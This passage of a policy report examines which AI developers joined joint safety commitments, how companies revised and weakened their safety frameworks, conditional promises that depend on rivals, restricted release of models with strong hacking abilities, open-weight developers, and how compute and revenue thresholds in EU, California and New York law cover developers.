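| Thinking Machines, Reflection AI, Safe Superintelligence | No | No | No | No |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have taken part in every joint commitment since 2024. They are also the only companies to have had the most capable model since GPT-4, so a commitment about abilities that no model has shown before covers the companies most likely to develop them first.

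Coverage is much worse among developers that can reproduce known abilities. Seven developers had passed GPT-5 Pro's old record by June 2026, but two of them, Alibaba and Moonshot, have joined none of the four arrangements, and Z.ai has joined only the Seoul commitments. Z.ai and Moonshot also publish their weights. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, praised the White House accord because the leaders of "every major American lab" had signed it, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). He was roughly right about American labs, but the strongest open-weight models come from China.

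Chinese developers have made some promises at home. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, points to an article on how China's AI Safety Commitments mirror those from Seoul. DeepSeek's absence from the table therefore shows only that it has made no joint promises with its American rivals, and it may still have made some in China.

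### Whether signatories kept their promises

By December 2025, 12 of the 20 Seoul signatories had published a safety framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The remaining six had published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Z.ai and Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute. Most of these six have released model weights, so the promise to publish a framework went unfulfilled mainly at developers that lose control of their models once they release them.

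Some frameworks also leave out the hardest promise, which is to stop deploying or developing a model under stated conditions. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the 12 frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. Only six companies had both: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Abu Dhabi-based G42. The Seoul text mentions both, so fewer than a third of signatories had set out their stopping conditions as agreed.

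The Midas Project (2025), a non-profit that monitors AI companies, reached a similar conclusion in February 2025, when the frameworks were due. It found that most of the original 16 signatories, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not fully kept their promise. METR later listed frameworks from Meta and xAI, but still none from Mistral.

#### The White House promises of 2023

The most detailed check of whether companies kept their promises covers eight commitments that 15 companies made to the White House in 2023. Apple joined them in 2024. Wang and colleagues divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outsiders test its models or ran a programme to detect insider threats. They looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024.

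The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, with 13 per cent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, each with at least 60 per cent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

These scores measure disclosure as much as conduct. A company that guards its weights well may prefer not to explain how, and most of the commitments did not require publication. Some commitments also made little sense for some signatories, such as companies that hardly develop models themselves. The Forum's members may have scored well because they are large, publish a lot and have staff for this sort of work. The study can't show whether membership changed their behaviour.

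The wording of the 2023 commitments also shows how a promise can fail to cover companies behind the frontier. The first seven companies' promises applied only to models more powerful than GPT-4 and every other model then released, so they would not have covered a later model that only matched GPT-4. When eight more companies joined in September, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the company's own best. This extended the commitments to companies behind the frontier that had signed.

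The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that outside checks on companies' safety frameworks remain limited. Most frameworks are new, companies publish little about how they apply them, and there are no standard external audits. The White House accord could help with the lack of standard audits, but if each company picks its own auditor and tests, the results will be hard to compare.

#### How the promises changed

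A company can also avoid breaking a commitment by revising it. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the public versions of 12 developers' safety frameworks and traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions by seven companies. He counted a change as material if it altered, for example, a commitment's scope, threshold or consequences. He then checked whether a reader of the company's own account of the revision would learn that that particular commitment had changed, and in which direction.

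| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | Strengthened | Added | Material changes the company did not clearly identify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1.0 to 2.0 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% |
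| Microsoft, first version to 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% |
| xAI, four revisions | 43 | 23 | 22 | No account published |

About three-quarters of the material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Companies failed to clearly identify 70 per cent of these changes, compared with 52 per cent of the changes that strengthened a commitment. Google DeepMind, for instance, had defined one threshold partly by a doubling of the pace of AI research. It dropped that figure and announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

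In the last column, a change counts as disclosed only if the company said enough for a reader to know what had happened to the particular commitment. In about half of the cases counted as undisclosed, the company did mention the general type of commitment that had changed. If such partial announcements count as disclosure, the overall rate of undisclosed change falls from 64 to 30 per cent.

Zhu used Anthropic's Claude models for much of the coding and to check its consistency, and no other person coded the documents independently. The models' classifications often differed on whether a company had announced a change fully or partly, but much less on the change's direction. A simple count also gives a reworded procedure the same weight as a deleted promise to stop. Zhu counted changes that both strengthened and weakened a commitment as weakening. Leaving those cases out reduces the share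 of weakening changes from 75 to 70 per cent, so the general trend doesn't depend on this choice.

Some of the weakening may not harm safety. Early frameworks contained detailed rules about tests that soon became outdated, and a company may have replaced a precise but useless rule with a vaguer one that works better. But vaguer promises are harder for rivals to check, and a developer deciding whether to hold back needs to know what the others will do.

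### Promises that depend on rivals

In its February 2026 revision, Anthropic abandoned its earlier promise to reduce the risks of its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a collective action problem as the reason. If a careful developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

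The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Some promises still hold regardless of what rivals do. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research centre on AI governance, gives the example of models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic will keep at least its existing protections for these models, including classifiers (programs that detect and block dangerous requests).

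An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets out three promises that depend on competitors. They mostly concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic uses to mean models that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research. In February it defined this roughly as making two years' worth of earlier progress in one, but it has since revised the definition. The table follows the July 2026 version of the policy.

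| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and release until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| All competitors that have or will soon have such a model can make strong arguments for its safety | To match or exceed their overall protection, and to delay if necessary |
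| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The table does not cover a situation in which several companies have such models and one of them is careless, so Anthropic makes no promise to delay in that case. It does say it would strongly consider a pause even in cases the appendix does not cover. Anthropic (2026) had already clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate.

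This gap matters more as the number of developers grows, because the second promise requires strong evidence about every competitor with such a model. That evidence is hard to get when companies disclose little.

Anthropic has put some limits on arguments of this kind. If it justifies going ahead partly by pointing to the risks that other companies' models already pose, it must explain the comparison and what it did to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body within Anthropic, must approve the risk report along with the chief executive. Anthropic also promises to admit when a model poses a serious risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the total risk.

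Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended the change by saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (PC Gamer, *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who had pushed for the change, points out that earlier versions already allowed Anthropic to revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones, but admits that Anthropic was responsible for giving people a different impression. thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the revision as abandoning many commitments, including one not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous.

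Release norms depend more on what rivals can now expect from Anthropic than on whether it broke a promise. If a developer would stop regardless of what others do, rivals can predict what it will do, but it may lose its influence if nobody follows. A conditional promise requires less sacrifice and could encourage rivals to improve, since Anthropic has said it will match them. It works only if rivals can meet the condition and Anthropic can tell that they have.

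#### How one release could loosen several policies

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 contains a similar clause. Normally OpenAI does not release a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field "until the associated risks that they pose are sufficiently minimized". But if another company releases a comparable system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce its own requirements. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that reducing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other company's.

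Meta's framework had a similar effect because of how it defined risk. In the version METR quoted in December 2025, the thresholds depended on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. Once another public model could enable the same attack, Meta's model would no longer do so uniquely.

Suppose that a follower publishes the weights of a model that could help a beginner make a biological weapon. The effects might be as follows:

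- *Meta* could conclude that its own comparable model falls below its threshold.
- *OpenAI* could consider weaker safeguards. Since people can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, almost any protection would be stronger than the follower's.
- *Anthropic* would keep its existing protections against biological misuse, but it could argue that another model adds little to the danger. If the follower's model could also automate AI research, Anthropic could no longer claim to be clearly in the lead.

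Each company could be right that relaxing its own safeguards makes little difference once the follower's model is public. But if they all did so, an attacker could choose from several models, including better ones than the follower's. The clauses therefore make a single exception more harmful, because one release can now permit other developers to relax their safeguards under their own rules.

This is so far only a possibility. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that the situation it was preparing for had not yet arisen. Companies have other reasons to keep safeguards, including their customers, their reputations and the law. It would be odd, though, to demand that a company spend heavily on restricting something everyone can download. A better clause would define in advance how closely the other model must match and require an outsider to confirm the match.

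### Restricting models that are good at hacking

The clearest common practice of 2026, restricting access to a new model at first, did not come from a joint commitment. In April, Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking ability, only to selected organisations through Project Glasswing. The project's partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. They were supposed to find and repair flaws in widely used software before attackers had a similar tool. Later in the year, OpenAI also restricted access to GPT-6 Astra at first, as did Google with Gemini 4 Argon.

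Each of the three record-holders has therefore limited access to a model with strong cyber abilities, though none of the four arrangements in the first table requires this. OpenAI had begun vetting users for advanced cyber work in February, two months before Project Glasswing, so the other two companies did not simply copy Anthropic. Each company could have made this decision on its own, since all three faced the same danger and could see what the others were doing.

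It is harder to say whether this practice amounts to a norm. AI21 Labs followed OpenAI's GPT-2 release schedule even though it did not share OpenAI's worry. The three leaders of 2026, however, all seem to have been worried about hacking, and restricted access also suits a company with too little computing power to serve everyone. The evidence for a norm would be stronger if one of them thought its model was safe enough for the public but still waited because the others were waiting.

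Restricted release also treats rivals and customers unequally. Google and Microsoft could use Anthropic's model to protect their software, while smaller companies had to wait for the repairs. This may still be the best use of a few months, since the largest suppliers maintain software that many others depend on. But companies outside the group have to trust that the developer chose its partners for their importance to security, not their business value.

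Only about three months after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, Moonshot had a model that could occasionally complete the testing institutes' 32-step simulated attack. Moonshot has joined none of the four arrangements. Defenders had more than three months before an open-weight model could complete the attack reliably.

### Developers that publish their weights

DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Mistral instead let people download their main models. Mistral has also signed both the Seoul commitments and the EU code, so a developer can release its weights and still join common arrangements. But developers cannot restrict access to a model whose weights are public, so these three can follow the leaders' practice only by delaying a release or keeping some models private.

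Supporters of open models defend them partly on safety grounds. Mark Zuckerberg made the best-known case in July 2024, when Meta released the largest Llama 3 model. He wrote that open models would ensure that "power isn't concentrated in the hands of a small number of companies". He also argued that they would be safer because many people could examine them, and that large institutions with plenty of computing power could use them to hold off small groups of attackers who had the same models.

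The argument about concentration is strong when only three companies set capability records. Restricted release makes it stronger, because those companies then also decide who may use a new ability. The argument about attackers depends more on the kind of danger. A software company with a better model and more computers can often fix flaws faster than criminals exploit them, but that advantage is less useful against a biological weapon, for which a defender may have no quick remedy.

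In 2024, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave a more practical reason for publishing models. He thought that keeping a model closed would protect a company only briefly, because others would catch up, and that publishing it helped to attract talented people. Competitors in this market do catch up quickly, which supports his first point.

Meta has since moved away from the position Zuckerberg defended in 2024, when he said the company could afford to give models away because it did not make its money by selling access to them. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Meta had published the weights of its Llama models, but in April 2026 it released Muse Spark through an API without publishing the weights.

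Safety may have contributed to Meta's move away from open release, but so may the growing cost of its models and the prospect of selling access. A developer can stop releasing models openly without any agreement, much as Chinese companies started without one. The developers that still release openly matter more for release norms than Meta does, because its decision provides little protection as long as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai publish models that are nearly as good.

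### Amodei's proposal and the accord

Dario Amodei's call in September 2026 for the industry to slow down together tried to go beyond parallel decisions of this kind. The response fit the pattern of the joint commitments. Other leaders quickly agreed in principle, while Aidan Gomez of Cohere, a smaller developer that would have to accept the result, objected.

The White House accord followed before the end of the month. It gave the leaders a forum for agreeing on standards, and according to the text published by The Western Journal, it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The accord covers how companies supervise their models but not the pace of development, so Zuckerberg, who signed it, and Amodei could both accept outside auditors without agreeing on whether anyone needs to slow down.

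A slowdown among the signatories would also have to deal with followers. If the leaders halve their pace while a follower six months behind continues at full speed, the follower gains half a month every month and catches up after a year. A follower four months behind would catch up in eight months, and one eight months behind would take sixteen.

This calculation probably exaggerates how fast followers would catch up, because they would have less to copy if the leaders released less. Still, it suggests that a pact among the leaders alone could allow months of safety work but would need more members to last for years. Six years after the 2020 workshop, the leaders have a lead of similar length, and several of the followers they would need for a longer pact have not joined any joint arrangement.

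### Whom the laws cover

Laws can bind developers that refuse to sign joint commitments, provided the legal definitions cover them. The European Union, California and New York all use training compute to decide which developers have the heaviest duties, and the two states also use revenue.

| Law | Main threshold for the heaviest duties | Developers above the compute threshold |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the European Commission | Twelve by June 2025 on Epoch AI's estimates, and probably Alibaba and Thinking Machines since |
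| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | More than 10^26 FLOP, and over $500 million in yearly revenue including affiliates | OpenAI, xAI and perhaps Anthropic on Epoch's estimates; others may have passed it without disclosing their compute |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same two tests, after amendments | The same |

Counts of developers are uncertain because they rest on outsiders' estimates. Google, for example, has almost certainly had the hardware to pass 10^26 FLOP but has not disclosed enough to confirm it. Regulators can ask for the true figures, so they should know more than the public.

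Most new entrants fall below these thresholds. Thinking Machines' Inkling slightly exceeds the European threshold, Reflection's Beam may exceed it, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro falls 3 per cent short. No neolab is known to have come near California's threshold of 10^26.

Compute is a poor guide to how models from different developers compare in ability. DeepSeek-V4-Pro outscored xAI's Grok 4 with about a fiftieth of the compute, so California's compute threshold covers Grok 4 but not the stronger DeepSeek model. Distillation makes compute an even less reliable guide.

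The European Commission can designate a model on the basis of its abilities, even if the model used less than 10^25 FLOP. It may not do so quickly enough, however, because a follower can publish a model's weights on the day it announces the model. A later designation can still impose duties on the developer, but it cannot take back copies people have already downloaded.

The revenue test creates a different exception. Under favourable assumptions, the start-up with $1 billion in the earlier cost example could pass California's compute threshold by spending half its money on one training run. Without a product it would have almost no revenue, so it would not have to write and publish a safety framework. It would still have to publish basic information about a model it released and report serious safety incidents. Safe Superintelligence is the obvious candidate for this exception.

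A company's revenue indicates how easily it can afford the paperwork, but it doesn't measure what the company's model can do. There are still good reasons to spare small companies. Even Anthropic, which wants outsiders to judge developers' safety arguments, recommends avoiding unnecessary burdens on smaller developers.

#### When a promise becomes law

California makes some voluntary promises mandatory for developers above a certain size. These developers must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. If they make a material change to it, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Signatories of the EU code must send each framework update to the Commission's AI Office within five business days, with a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed.

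Developers still write their own frameworks, so they can change what they must comply with. According to Zhu, companies did not clearly identify 60 per cent of material changes in revisions made before California's law took effect, and 67 per cent in those made afterwards. The increase means little because there were only three revisions before and five after, but there is no sign that the law has made companies more open. Zhu argues that companies should have to list every material change and its direction, because a general justification can leave readers unable to find what changed.

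Anthropic also keeps its voluntary policy separate from its compliance framework for the California law, so the clauses about rivals in the *Responsible Scaling Policy* are not necessarily the rules that California would enforce. The framework's changelog describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. Anthropic withdrew the first three, so readers can't check the changelog against them.

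Fixed thresholds will also miss more followers as training becomes more efficient. If the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years and drop below the European threshold a month or so later. California's threshold would miss even the first follower to reach that ability with slightly less compute. Lowering the thresholds every year would keep such followers covered, but would also cover many developers whose models pose no particular danger.
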